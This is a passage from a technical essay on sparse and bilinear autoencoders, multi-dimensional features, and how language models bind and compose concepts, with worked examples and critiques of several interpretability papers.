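Even a large and reliable effect would not show that the model combines formality and emotion non-additively, because the test compares categories of output words. Suppose an ordinary latent for casual intensifiers raises the scores of "totally", "literally" and "absolutely" by 1 and leaves the other nine words unchanged. The interaction across the four categories is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, although the latent adds the same fixed vector whichever other latents are active. Claflin's result is similar in that the casual and emotional words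 drive the interaction.

As controls, Claflin also changed the linear weights and tested latent 1113, which had not responded to the four conditions. Neither control produced a significant interaction. This result makes it less likely that every intervention would pass the test, but it does not rule out a latent for intensifiers. A more direct test would switch the autoencoder's own formality and emotion latents on and off in all four combinations and calculate the second difference of the model's scores with and without the interaction part.

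It is also unclear what latent 4022 stands for. Claflin looked for the text that most strongly activated the secondary latents and found mostly punctuation marks and words such as "that".

### Latents that are quadratic in the activation

A bilinear autoencoder multiplies before there are any latents to combine. Gauderis, Dooms and other researchers had described the design in earlier work. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, used it to find curved structures in activations, and Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, developed it further. In a standard encoder, a latent's strength depends on the match $w_i^\top x$ between the activation and one direction. The simplest bilinear latent squares the match, and more complex ones add or subtract several squares. In general,

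$$z_i = x^\top W_i x, \qquad \hat{X} = \sum_i z_i W_i$$

where $W_i$ is a symmetric matrix. For a single squared match, $W_i = w_i w_i^\top$. The decoder aims to reconstruct $X = xx^\top$, the table of all products of two dimensions of the activation. For $x = (2, 1)$, this is

$$xx^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The decoder is still a weighted sum of fixed components, with no interaction terms between latents. The components are now matrices instead of vectors.

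For an activation with 1,024 dimensions, $X$ has about a million entries. Training avoids computing them by expanding the squared error:

$$\|\hat{X} - X\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j K_{ij} - 2\sum_i z_i^2 + \|x\|^4$$

$K_{ij}$ measures the overlap between two latents' matrices. It is $(w_i^\top w_j)^2$ when each latent is a single squared match.

Dooms and colleagues argue that adding or subtracting squares lets one latent express logical combinations. Let the first two dimensions represent two concepts, and consider three quadratic latents:

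| Activation | $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ | $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ | $x_1 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The points where $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has a given value form a circle. Unequal weights on the squares make it an ellipse, and more dimensions make it an ellipsoid. Dooms and colleagues call this a detector for the first and second concepts together. With a threshold of 1.5, the sum picks out (1, 1) from the first four rows, but it also picks out (2, 0), where the second concept is absent.

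Subtracting the squares gives a latent whose contours are hyperbolas. It is positive when the first concept is present alone, negative when the second is present alone, and zero when both are present equally. Dooms and colleagues describe it as "first and not second". But it is also positive when both are present and the first is stronger, as at (2, 1), so "first more than second" is closer.

Neither latent contains an interaction between the two concepts. The second difference over the first four rows is $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$ for the sum and $0 - 1 + 1 + 0 = 0$ for the difference. Each is a separate function of $x_1$ plus a separate function of $x_2$. The product $x_1 x_2$ does contain an interaction, because it is zero unless both concepts are present. A bilinear latent can represent it too, by subtracting squares along the diagonals:

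$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x_1 + x_2)^2 - (x_1 - x_2)^2\right]$$

A product in the encoder still does not show that the network has combined anything. If an activation is the plain sum of a star vector $a$ and a coffee vector $c$, then

$$xx^\top = aa^\top + cc^\top + ac^\top + ca^\top$$

The last two terms appear only when both concepts are present. They arise because the autoencoder squares the activation, so any two vectors that occur together produce them. A bilinear latent could therefore respond to the combination of star and coffee even if the network represents Starbucks the same way as a film star drinking coffee.

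### What squaring loses

Multiplying an activation $x$ by −1 leaves $xx^\top$ unchanged, so $x$ and $-x$ are the same to the decoder. Dooms and colleagues consider this an advantage when a network uses both ends of a direction for one concept, because a bilinear autoencoder then needs only one latent and a standard one needs two. It is a disadvantage when the two ends represent different concepts. For example, in the toy networks of Anders and colleagues, described earlier, the two features in each set lay at opposite ends of an axis, so the pairs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) shared no features but had the same $xx^\top$.

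In a larger activation, usually only the overall sign is lost. Suppose the activation is $u + w$ for one concept and $u - w$ for its opposite, where $u$ represents the rest of the text. The cross terms $uw^\top$ and $wu^\top$ have opposite signs for the two concepts, so a latent that uses them can distinguish the concepts, while a latent that only squares the match with $w$ cannot.

Squaring also makes it harder to intervene on the language model. The reconstructed table $\hat{X}$ is generally not the square of any activation, so researchers can't insert it into the model directly. They would first have to find the activation whose square is closest, then choose its sign. Both papers leave causal tests to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the language model uses these quadratic latents.

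### Reconstruction and stability

Dooms and colleagues compared three versions on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. In the atomic version, each latent is a single squared match. In the composite version, each latent is a sparse mixture of squares from a shared set of 16,384, averaging about 16 per latent. The quadratic version allows unrestricted mixtures. The quadratic version had the best reconstruction, followed by the composite and then the atomic. This order is expected because each version can represent everything the more restricted ones can, but from the size of the gaps they conclude that much of the structure in activations has more than one dimension.

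Most composite latents needed no more than about five dimensions, while quadratic latents typically used many more. One composite latent placed uses of "drug" between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another distinguished uses of "in" before a time from uses before a place.

Comparing the reconstruction error with that of a standard autoencoder requires a conversion, because one error is measured on $xx^\top$ and the other on $x$. If the activation and its reconstruction both have length 1 and the standard squared error is $s$, the error on the products is

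$$\|xx^\top - \hat{x}\hat{x}^\top\|^2 = 2s - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2$$

An error of 0.10 thus becomes 0.195. After this conversion, the bilinear autoencoders had lower error than a TopK autoencoder at most layers in both papers. In a longer training run of 256 million tokens, Dooms and Gauderis reached an error of 0.14, where 0 is perfect.

However, the lower error doesn't show that quadratic latents describe activations more simply. The standard autoencoder was trained to reconstruct $x$, not its products, and the codes are not equally sparse. The TopK autoencoders used 50 active latents in the earlier paper and 32 in the later one. The bilinear encoder has no cutoff, so many latents have small nonzero values. Training encourages each latent to concentrate its activity on a few tokens, but does not limit how many latents contribute at one token. When Dooms and Gauderis tried TopK selection in a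 bilinear autoencoder, they needed more than 500 active latents to match their other versions.

The stability results differ sharply between the whole autoencoder and its individual latents. Dooms and Gauderis compared autoencoders directly from their weights, without running any text through them:

| Comparison | Whole autoencoder | Individual latents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, different random seeds | Over 99% | Not given |
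| 2025 paper, different sparsity penalties | About 98% when sparsity is similar | 50% to 60% |
| 2026 paper, different sparsity penalties | Above 90% when sparsity is similar | 15% to 50% |

A linear autoencoder without a sparsity requirement behaves similarly. It learns the subspace that contains the most variance, which is usually unique, but many choices of axes for that subspace are equally good. Bilinear autoencoders are linear in $xx^\top$, and their sparsity requirement is fairly weak.

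Dooms and Gauderis argue that consistency of the whole subspace matters more than consistency of its parts, because people can analyze a subspace without choosing axes. This is reasonable if the aim is to find curved structures. But someone who wants to know which parts a network reuses needs to identify those parts, and two autoencoders can find the same subspace but divide it into different parts.

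### Features with more than one dimension

A network might represent the day of the week as a position on a circle, which occupies two dimensions that mean little separately. Engels, Michaud and colleagues argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some language model features, including those for days and months, have this form. A standard autoencoder gives each latent a single direction, so it needs several latents to represent such a feature.

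Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyze how many latents this takes. Suppose an activation lies somewhere on a circle of radius 1, and only one latent may be active. To keep the distance between the activation and its reconstruction below 0.1, some latent must point within about 5.7 degrees of every position. This takes 32 evenly spaced latents if strengths can't be negative. In general, if the feature has $d$ dimensions and activations of length $t$, the number of latents needed for a maximum error $\varepsilon$ grows at least in proportion to

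$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d-1}$$

With two active latents, a dictionary of only four directions at right angles could represent the circle exactly, because every position lies between two of them. But the L1 penalty favours a larger dictionary, for the same reason that it favours compound latents. A position halfway between two directions has a penalty of 1.41 with two latents and 1 with a latent of its own. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding an in-between direction lowers the loss, and that the number of directions keeps growing until neighbouring ones are close together relative to the strength of the penalty.

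Their alternative gives each feature a group of decoder vectors. If $D_k$ contains the vectors of group $k$ and $a_k$ their strengths, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_k D_k a_k$$

The encoder keeps the groups with the greatest total strength and sets all others to zero. Within an active group, the strengths can be positive or negative, and there is no sparsity penalty. A separate penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than necessary. The decoder is still a plain sum of vectors, so this design removes the error due to multi-dimensional features without interaction terms.

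Dalili and Mahdavi compared this design with other autoencoders for GPT-2, using the same training data and number of tokens. The design reduced feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one, from 11.4% with standard TopK selection to 4.6%. Scores for how well descriptions of the latents predicted their activity were nearly the same, 0.833 and 0.831. The groups explained slightly less of the variance, 98.9% compared with 99.3%.

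One GPT-2 group with six vectors responded to days, months, years and seasons. Engels and colleagues had found 35 latents for days, months and years in a standard autoencoder, according to Dalili and Mahdavi. The group's subspace also preserved the cyclic order of the seasons. But 90% of the variance in the activations for these temporal concepts spanned 14 dimensions, more than six vectors can span. Some of that variance may come from other properties of the text, or other groups may represent part of the temporal information.

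A group may also contain several features. Days, months and years often occur in the same passages, so putting them in one group reduces the number of active groups, just as a compound latent reduces the number of active latents. Grouping avoids splitting a circle into many directions, but it can still merge features that merely occur together. Dalili and Mahdavi also note that finding a subspace does not explain how the values inside it are organized.

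### Telling a curved feature from a composed one

A curved feature can easily look like an interaction. Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an autoencoder has a latent for each day. For text about the night between Monday and Tuesday, the activation might lie on the circle halfway between the two days. If the encoder gives both latents a strength of 0.5, their sum points in the right direction but has a length of only 0.90, because the straight line between two points on a circle passes inside it.

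The decoder could supply the missing 0.10 with a product term. The product of the strengths is 0.25, so the term would be a vector of length 0.40 scaled by this product. Someone inspecting the decoder would then find an interaction between "Monday" and "Tuesday", even though the network represents only an intermediate value of one variable. An additive decoder would work equally well if the encoder increased both strengths to 0.555.

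The parts of a composed concept can vary separately, as with the yellow and red shovels and cars, so researchers can calculate a second difference. But the values of a curved feature, such as days of the week, are mutually exclusive. No day is both Monday and Tuesday, so there is no activation for the "both" condition, even though the two latents can be active together.

The direction of the extra vector also provides evidence. For the two days, it lies in the plane of the Monday and Tuesday directions. In the Starbucks example, the brand component $(0, 0, 1)$ is perpendicular to both star and coffee. This test is less clear for a helix or a sphere, which has more dimensions than two latents can span, so researchers would have to compare the extra vector with the subspace of the whole feature.

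The bilinear latent $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has the same value everywhere on a circle, so it can indicate that a text mentions a month but not which one. Squaring also gives opposite months in that plane, such as January and July, the same value. The group of vectors in a subspace autoencoder preserves the position on the circle because it keeps both coordinates and their signs.

It would be useful to fit a subspace autoencoder and then test whether products between its groups reduce the remaining error on new text. If products helped only before the latents were grouped, curvature would be the better explanation. If a product between star and coffee groups still improved the reconstruction of "Starbucks", curvature within either group could not explain the improvement, but the brand could have its own direction that the autoencoder missed.

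## Binding and new combinations of known parts

Suppose a network has to represent a red square and a blue circle in one activation, and an additive dictionary has one latent for each colour and each shape. All four latents are then active. They are also active for a blue square and a red circle, and the order in which a decoder adds vectors makes no difference:

$$d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{square}} + d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{circle}} = d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}} + d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{circle}}$$

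The code records which colours and shapes are present, but not which colour belongs to which shape. Two scenes with the same colours and shapes in different pairings can therefore activate the same latents. If the activation strengths also match, the scenes have the same code, so a decoder that multiplies latents, such as PolySAE's, can't separate them either.

### Systematicity and the tensor product

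Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general version of this complaint about neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Someone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity and argued that it exists because the two thoughts have the same parts, combined in the same way. A network that only lists its active concepts gives both thoughts the same representation. A network with a separate unit for each whole thought represents them differently, but it could just as easily have learned only one of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore argued that representations must have parts and a structure that relates them.

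Paul Smolensky's answer, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems* (1990), was to multiply vectors. A structure has roles, such as "the one who loves", and fillers, such as "John". If $r_i$ is the vector for role $i$ and $f_i$ is the vector for whatever fills it, the whole structure is

$$B = \sum_i r_i f_i^\top$$

Each term is a table that contains every number in $r_i$ multiplied by every number in $f_i$. For the coloured shapes, let the shapes be the roles, with square $= (1,0)$ and circle $= (0,1)$, and let the colours be the fillers, with red $= (1,0)$ and blue $= (0,1)$. The two scenes are now different:

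$$\text{red square, blue circle: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{blue square, red circle: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

To find the colour of the square, we multiply its role vector by the table. This picks out the top row, which is $(1,0)$, or red, in the first scene and $(0,1)$, or blue, in the second. If the shape vectors overlap, the result also includes some of the circle's colour. With circle $= (0.6, 0.8)$, the top row for the first scene is $(1, 0.6)$, so red is still strongest but there is some blue. Superposition causes the same kind of interference.

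The tensor product is multiplicative in its parts. For a single object, the second difference between the colours and shapes is

$$B(\text{red square}) - B(\text{blue square}) - B(\text{red circle}) + B(\text{blue circle}) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is not zero, so no fixed vectors for "red" and "square" can add up to these tables. But the tensor product is a plain sum over objects. The table for the whole scene is the table for the red square plus the table for the blue circle. An additive decoder can therefore reconstruct every scene exactly if it has one latent for each pair of a colour and a shape.

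Like Olah's arrangement with a separate unit for every colour and shape, this takes $n \times m$ latents for $n$ shapes and $m$ colours, while the representation has only $n + m$ parts. Such a dictionary also hides the parts more thoroughly than the Starbucks latent did. The cosine similarity between two pair latents is the product of the similarities of their parts:

$$\cos(r f^\top, r' f'^\top) = \cos(r, r') \cdot \cos(f, f')$$

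The decoder directions for "red square" and "red circle" have a dot product of $0 \times 1 = 0$, so they are at right angles even though both contain red. A meta-SAE would not find the connection either, because it breaks each direction into a sum of pieces, and these two directions have no piece in common. To find the parts, someone has to arrange the directions by shape and colour and then factor them, which requires knowing the roles and fillers in advance.

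### Tensor products in a model that plays Othello

A board game is convenient for testing this because the squares are obvious roles and the pieces are obvious fillers. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that other researchers had trained on 20 million transcripts of Othello games. The model receives only sequences of moves and predicts which legal moves could come next, but its activations contain the state of the board. For each of the 64 squares, a linear probe classifies the square with 99% accuracy as empty, holding a piece of the player to move, or holding an opponent's piece. The paper calls these three states "colours", and probing for them takes $64 \times 3 = 192$ directions, one for each combination of square and colour.

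The tensor product probe replaces these separate directions with shared parts. It learns a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each colour, and a linear map $M$ that turns the model's activation $h$, which has 512 numbers, into a table $B$. It then scores each pair:

$$B = M(h), \qquad \text{score}(s, c) = r_s^\top B f_c$$

This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with 52 numbers for each square and two for each colour. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the 192 linear directions.

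Most of this saving comes from removing a redundancy in the linear probe, not from sharing parts between squares. Adding the same amount to a square's three scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so each square needs only two directions, which would already reduce the linear probe to 65,536 numbers. Lee and colleagues also tested whether the 192 directions are simply low-rank, meaning that they nearly fit into a space of fewer dimensions. When they cut the linear probe to the size of the tensor product probe, its accuracy fell to 85%, and it needed about 50% more numbers to reach 99%. This comparison favours the tensor product probe, because they trained it at its reduced size but cut down the linear probe after training.

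One of their controls shows why high accuracy is weak evidence for shared parts. They gave each of the 192 square-colour pairs its own random vector and represented each board as the sum of its 64 vectors. The squares share nothing in this code, yet a tensor product probe trained on it also reached 99% accuracy. It could do so because 192 random vectors in 512 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear map can send each one to any chosen output.

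The vectors that the probe learned for the squares are more informative. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares that touch it on the board. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random code and 3% for a probe trained on boards with random colours. One axis of the colour vectors separated empty squares from occupied ones, and another separated the two players' pieces. So the linear directions share structure that comes from OthelloGPT and not just from the probe. The similarity between neighbouring squares' vectors is evidence that the network has a map of the board, but a network could have such a map without combining squares and colours by a reusable rule.

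Lee and colleagues also used the probe to change the colour of a square inside the model. OthelloGPT's predicted moves then matched the altered board with almost no errors across 1,000 test positions. This result doesn't favour the factored form, because the directions from the ordinary linear probes worked about as well. The researchers chose the strength of the change separately for each position, which makes success easier. They do not claim that OthelloGPT itself computes tensor products. A stronger test would leave one combination out of the probe's training data, such as an opponent's piece on C3, and predict its direction from the vectors for C3 and for opponents' pieces. The prediction should work if the network reuses the parts and fail on the random code.

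### Binding with added labels

Language models can also bind without multiplying roles by fillers. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models from the LLaMA and Pythia families short texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to keep Bob together with Thailand. They propose that it attaches the same label, which they call a binding ID, to both members of a pair. The activation at the $k$-th person or country is then a sum:

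$$\text{person: } f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \text{country: } f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E(e)$ represents the person and $f_A(a)$ the country, while the $b$ vectors depend only on which pair they belong to.

They tested this by intervening on LLaMA-30B. They averaged over 500 samples to get the difference between the first and second labels. They could then swap the labels without changing the people or countries by adding this difference to one activation and subtracting it from the other. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

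| Labels swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping the countries' labels made the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping both sets of labels restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the result depends on the vectors' direction. Altering the position information so that the two names traded places hardly changed the answers. The model therefore seems to rely on the labels rather than the positions.

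The labels also carry over between tasks, which is the kind of reuse that systematicity requires. In a version with three people and three countries, labels taken from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for labels from the original task and 0.33 for guessing. Labels from a task with short biographies did much worse, at 0.47. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound entities in another way, so the mechanism isn't universal.

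Addition works here because the model stores the people and countries at different tokens. If it added all four activations, the sum would contain the same people, countries and labels whichever way they were paired, so the binding would be lost again. A later step therefore has to compare labels across tokens. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads do this, since they compute attention scores by multiplying a vector from one position by a vector from another.

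An additive dictionary can describe each of these activations well. At "Thailand", one latent could represent the country and another could represent "second pair". Neither latent represents Bob, so a reader has to look for the token with the matching label to find out who lives in Thailand. Any multiplication in the network would happen between tokens, so a decoder that reconstructs one activation at a time can't show it.

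### What the theory of additive decoders guarantees

Systematicity also requires a network to handle combinations that it has never met. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, proved that additivity can make this possible. Their decoders have the form

$$f(z) = \sum_B f^{(B)}(z_B)$$

where each $z_B$ is a block of latents, such as the position of one object in an image. The functions $f^{(B)}$ can be highly nonlinear, so a decoder can draw each object in a complicated way as long as the image is the sum of the drawings.

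If the true process is also additive, its functions are nonlinear enough, and the learned decoder reconstructs the training data perfectly, then under some further conditions each learned block corresponds to exactly one true block, though possibly in different coordinates. The decoder is also correct for new combinations of block values, as long as each value appeared in the training data. In one experiment, the images contained two balls that moved up and down, and the training set never had both in the upper half. An additive decoder could draw both balls there, but an unrestricted one could not. On the unseen images, the learned latents matched the true heights with a score of 89.5 out of 100 for the additive decoder and 73.7 for the unrestricted one.

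This guarantee does not cover sparse autoencoders, even though their decoders are additive. Their decoders are also linear, and Lachapelle and colleagues give linear decoders as an example where the theorem fails. The activation $(2,1)$ is $2 \times (1,0) + 1 \times (0,1)$, but it is also $1.5 \times (1,1) + 0.5 \times (1,-1)$. Either pair of vectors can serve as a dictionary that reconstructs every activation in the plane, so perfect reconstruction isn't enough to determine which dictionary is right. Nonlinear functions remove this ambiguity because mixtures of them generally don't have the additive form.

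Sparse codes violate another condition, that the training data fill out a region in which all the latents can vary a little at once. If only a few latents are active together, the codes lie on lower-dimensional slices of that space. The theorem also assumes that the data has more dimensions than there are latents, which is the reverse of superposition. A sparse autoencoder has to rely on sparsity to choose between dictionaries.

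Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, extend the theory to concepts that interact. Their principle is that the parts of one concept interact in more complex ways than the parts of different concepts do. For example, the front and back halves of a car have to move together, while a car and the street can change separately, apart from effects such as a reflection. They measure complexity by the order of the derivatives that involve both concepts. When the concepts affect the same output but don't change each other's effects, the decoder is additive. The next order allows products of two latents. If each concept has one latent, the decoder then has the form

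$$f(z) = \sum_k f^k(z_k) + \sum_{j<k} c_{jk}\, z_j z_k$$

They prove that both guarantees, recovering the concepts and handling new combinations, can hold at this order as well. The second can hold because the effect of $z_j$ now changes linearly with $z_k$, so if we know how it changes for small values of $z_k$, we can extend the line to large ones. But the coefficient $c_{jk}$ still has to come from data in which both latents vary, so no theorem of this kind lets a decoder work out what "Starbucks" adds from examples that contain only stars or only coffee.

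The formula looks like PolySAE's decoder, but the result about recovering concepts doesn't apply to PolySAE. That result requires each latent's own contribution to be more complex than its interactions with others. PolySAE's decoder includes squares of single latents alongside products of two latents, and cubes alongside products of three, so a latent's own terms always have the same order as its interactions. PolySAE also has many more latents than dimensions.

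Brady and colleagues tested only whether their method separates objects in images, and left new combinations to future work. They trained a transformer with two penalties, one on interactions between concepts and one on the amount of information in the latents. On a dataset of simple shapes, one of their two separation scores rose from 57.0 without the penalties to 95.0 with both. With the information penalty alone, the score was 92.8, so the interaction penalty added little here.

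### A test on withheld combinations

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests new combinations directly, using synthetic activations that are exact weighted sums of known features. The test data consists of feature combinations left out of the training data. The task is to tell whether the strength of the first feature, $z_1$, is above 0.5.

The paper begins with three features in two dimensions, at most two of which are active at once. Features 1 and 2 occur together in training, and so do features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 occur together only in the test. To see what goes wrong, let the three directions be $(2, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. A linear probe with the weights $(0.5, 0.29)$ gives these scores:

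| Active features | Activation | Probe's score | True $z_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 = 0.8$, $z_2 = 0.9$ (training) | (1.15, 0.78) | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| $z_2 = 0.9$, $z_3 = 0.9$ (training) | (−0.90, 0) | −0.45 | 0 |
| $z_1 = 0.8$, $z_3 = 0.9$ (test) | (1.15, −0.78) | 0.35 | 0.8 |

In general, the score is $z_1 - 0.5\,z_3$. The probe makes no mistakes in training, because feature 1 is absent whenever feature 3 is active, so the score should be low anyway. In the test, feature 3 lowers the score when feature 1 is present. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses half the cases in which $z_1$ is above 0.5, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

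A different straight line would not solve the problem, because the boundary bends. The boundary at $z_1 = 0.5$ runs parallel to the direction of feature 2 for activations made from features 1 and 2, and parallel to the direction of feature 3 for activations made from features 1 and 3. These two lines meet at $(1, 0)$. The bend appears because three features are compressed into two dimensions. In the space of the three features, the boundary is flat.

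The activation still contains all the information. Every activation lies between two of the three directions, and only those two features can have produced it. An algorithm that finds the right pair can solve for both strengths exactly, but finding the pair is a nonlinear step. The number of extra dimensions a linear method needs grows quickly with the number of active features. For a million features with 100 active at a time, the paper estimates that nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions and linear ones about 20,000. These figures are rough because they ignore unknown constants. A typical transformer has about 4,000 dimensions.

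The main experiments use between 50 and 10,000 features with random directions. During training, feature 1 occurs only with features from the first half of the list, and during testing it occurs only with features from the second half. The paper compares three ways of using the activation. A linear probe reads it directly. A sparse autoencoder computes a code in one pass through its encoder. Per-sample sparse coding searches for a new code for each activation by repeatedly adjusting all the strengths to reduce the error and then shrinking them towards zero. It uses a dictionary but no encoder, so the search procedure is not fitted to the combinations seen in training.

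| Method | Dictionary | Accuracy on withheld combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | None | About 0.83 with up to 500 features |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned with the encoder | No consistent advantage over the probe |
| Per-sample search | Learned by alternating with the search | About 0.92 with up to 500 features, but below the probe at larger sizes |
| Per-sample search | The true directions | About 0.97 at every size |

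The last row suggests that the additive decoder is probably not at fault. The method in that row also describes each activation as a weighted sum, and it handles new combinations almost perfectly once it has the right directions. However, this doesn't show whether additive decoders are adequate for a real network, because the experiment's activations are sums by construction.

### Encoder or dictionary?

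To find out which part of the autoencoder fails, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* keeps the trained dictionary and replaces the encoder with the per-sample search. The paper measures recovery by matching each latent to a feature and correlating the learned strengths with the true ones. Recovery was about 0.15 to 0.4 with the encoder and hardly improved with the search. When the dictionary was also learned using the search, recovery was about 0.75 to 0.95. The autoencoders' decoder vectors often pointed in the wrong direction, although their lengths were right. The paper concludes that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

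That conclusion fits most of the autoencoders tested, but TopK is an exception at small sizes. With 100 features, the directions in the TopK autoencoder's dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and the search using this dictionary reached a recovery of 0.87 on withheld combinations. But only about half of the latents the encoder selected were correct, so the weaker part seems to have been the encoder rather than the dictionary.

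Another test in the toy setting also suggests that the problem lies in the encoder. Adding a hidden layer to it made recovery nearly perfect on the training combinations, but the autoencoder then represented features 1 and 3 together as if they were one of the training pairs. A more powerful encoder can therefore fit the training combinations better without learning to separate the features. A code may mislead anyone using it to decide whether a network has composed two concepts, since the encoder may represent an unfamiliar combination in terms of familiar ones.

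With 5,000 features, all the dictionaries were poor, including the one learned by the search. The paper takes this as evidence that learning dictionaries at scale is the main open problem. But a shortage of data could explain much of the failure. The comparison across sizes used 5,000 training examples with 10 active features each, so each feature appears in about 100 examples when there are 500 features, but in only five when there are 10,000. In a separate experiment with 100 features, the search's recovery rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the number of examples grew from 100 to 1,000, or from 10 to 100 appearances per feature. So the search succeeded at about the same number of appearances in both experiments. The autoencoders in the separate experiment did not improve with more data. Even with 100,000 examples, the ReLU and TopK versions stayed at about 0.35 to 0.45, and another version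 got worse.

The paper also applies the methods to real language models, but only on familiar kinds of text. With Gemma 2 2B, classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy across eight text-classification datasets when trained on codes from per-sample search, 94.6% on codes from a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% on the raw activations. With the much smaller Pythia-70M, the three averages were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. These results show that the search is practical with 16,384 latents. They provide little evidence about composition, because the test texts contained no combinations that were absent from the training texts.

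According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. One could build a simple version from the colours and objects used earlier. Researchers would remove every passage that mentions a yellow shovel from the autoencoder's training text, but keep passages about yellow cars and red shovels. They would then check whether the latents for "yellow" and "shovel" are both active when the phrase appears, and whether a per-sample search with the same dictionary finds them when the encoder does not. The language model's own training text would probably have included yellow shovels, so this would test whether the autoencoder generalises, not whether the model does.

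## Whether latents have additive effects on the model's output

An autoencoder could encode a yellow shovel correctly, with "yellow" and "shovel" both active and the activation equal to the sum of their contributions. The two latents' effects on the model's output might still not add up, because the layers after the activation are nonlinear. A neuron may stay inactive until its total input passes a threshold, and attention multiplies vectors from different positions. Layer normalisation rescales the whole activation by its size, so each contribution changes how much the others are scaled.

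### Four outputs for two latents

Suppose "star" and "coffee" latents each send an input of 1 to a later neuron, which fires by however much its total input exceeds 1. If $s$ and $c$ are 1 when the model keeps a latent's contribution and 0 when it doesn't, the score that the model gives "Starbucks" as the next token might be

$$1 + 0.5\,s + c + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s + c - 1)$$

| Contributions kept | Score for "Starbucks" |
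|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 |
| Star | 1.5 |
| Coffee | 2.0 |
| Both | 4.5 |

The second difference is $4.5 - 1.5 - 2.0 + 1.0 = 2$, although the activation is a plain sum in all four cases. Adding each latent alone to the empty case raises the score by 0.5 and 1.0, which predicts a joint gain of 1.5. Removing each latent alone from the full case lowers the score by 2.5 and 3.0, which predicts a joint loss of 5.5. The actual difference between the empty and full cases is 3.5, which is more than the single additions predict and less than the single removals predict.

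The errors are in the opposite direction when either latent is enough by itself. If the score is 3 with star alone, coffee alone or both together, removing one latent has no effect and removing both lowers the score by 2 points. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the two situations as AND and OR gates. Breaking one part at a time finds both parts of an AND gate but neither part of an OR gate, while restoring one part at a time does the reverse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third type, the ADDER gate, whose parts both methods find. Measuring all four conditions removes the need to know in advance which gate is present.

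### The additivity residual

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala extend this measurement to 16 latents. For each prompt, they take the 16 strongest latents at one layer and token, keep a subset $S$ of their contributions and subtract the rest:

$$h(S) = h_0 + \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i$$

Here $h_0$ contains everything else in the activation, including the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so keeping all 16 gives back the original activation exactly. The rest of the model then runs as usual, and $g(S)$ is the resulting output, typically the difference between the scores of a right and a wrong next token.

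An additive description gives each latent one fixed effect $\theta_i$ on the output. The additivity residual is the share of the output's variance across subsets that the best such description leaves unexplained:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\text{mean of } \big(g(S) - \theta_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\theta_i\big)^2}{\text{variance of } g(S)}$$

For the star and coffee example, the best additive predictions are 0.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 4.0. Each is wrong by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. Dividing this by the variance of the four scores, 1.81, gives a residual of 0.14. Even an output that responds only when both latents are active, with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, has a residual of only one third, because the best additive fit attributes part of the effect to each latent. Interactions can therefore matter in particular cases even when the residual is small.

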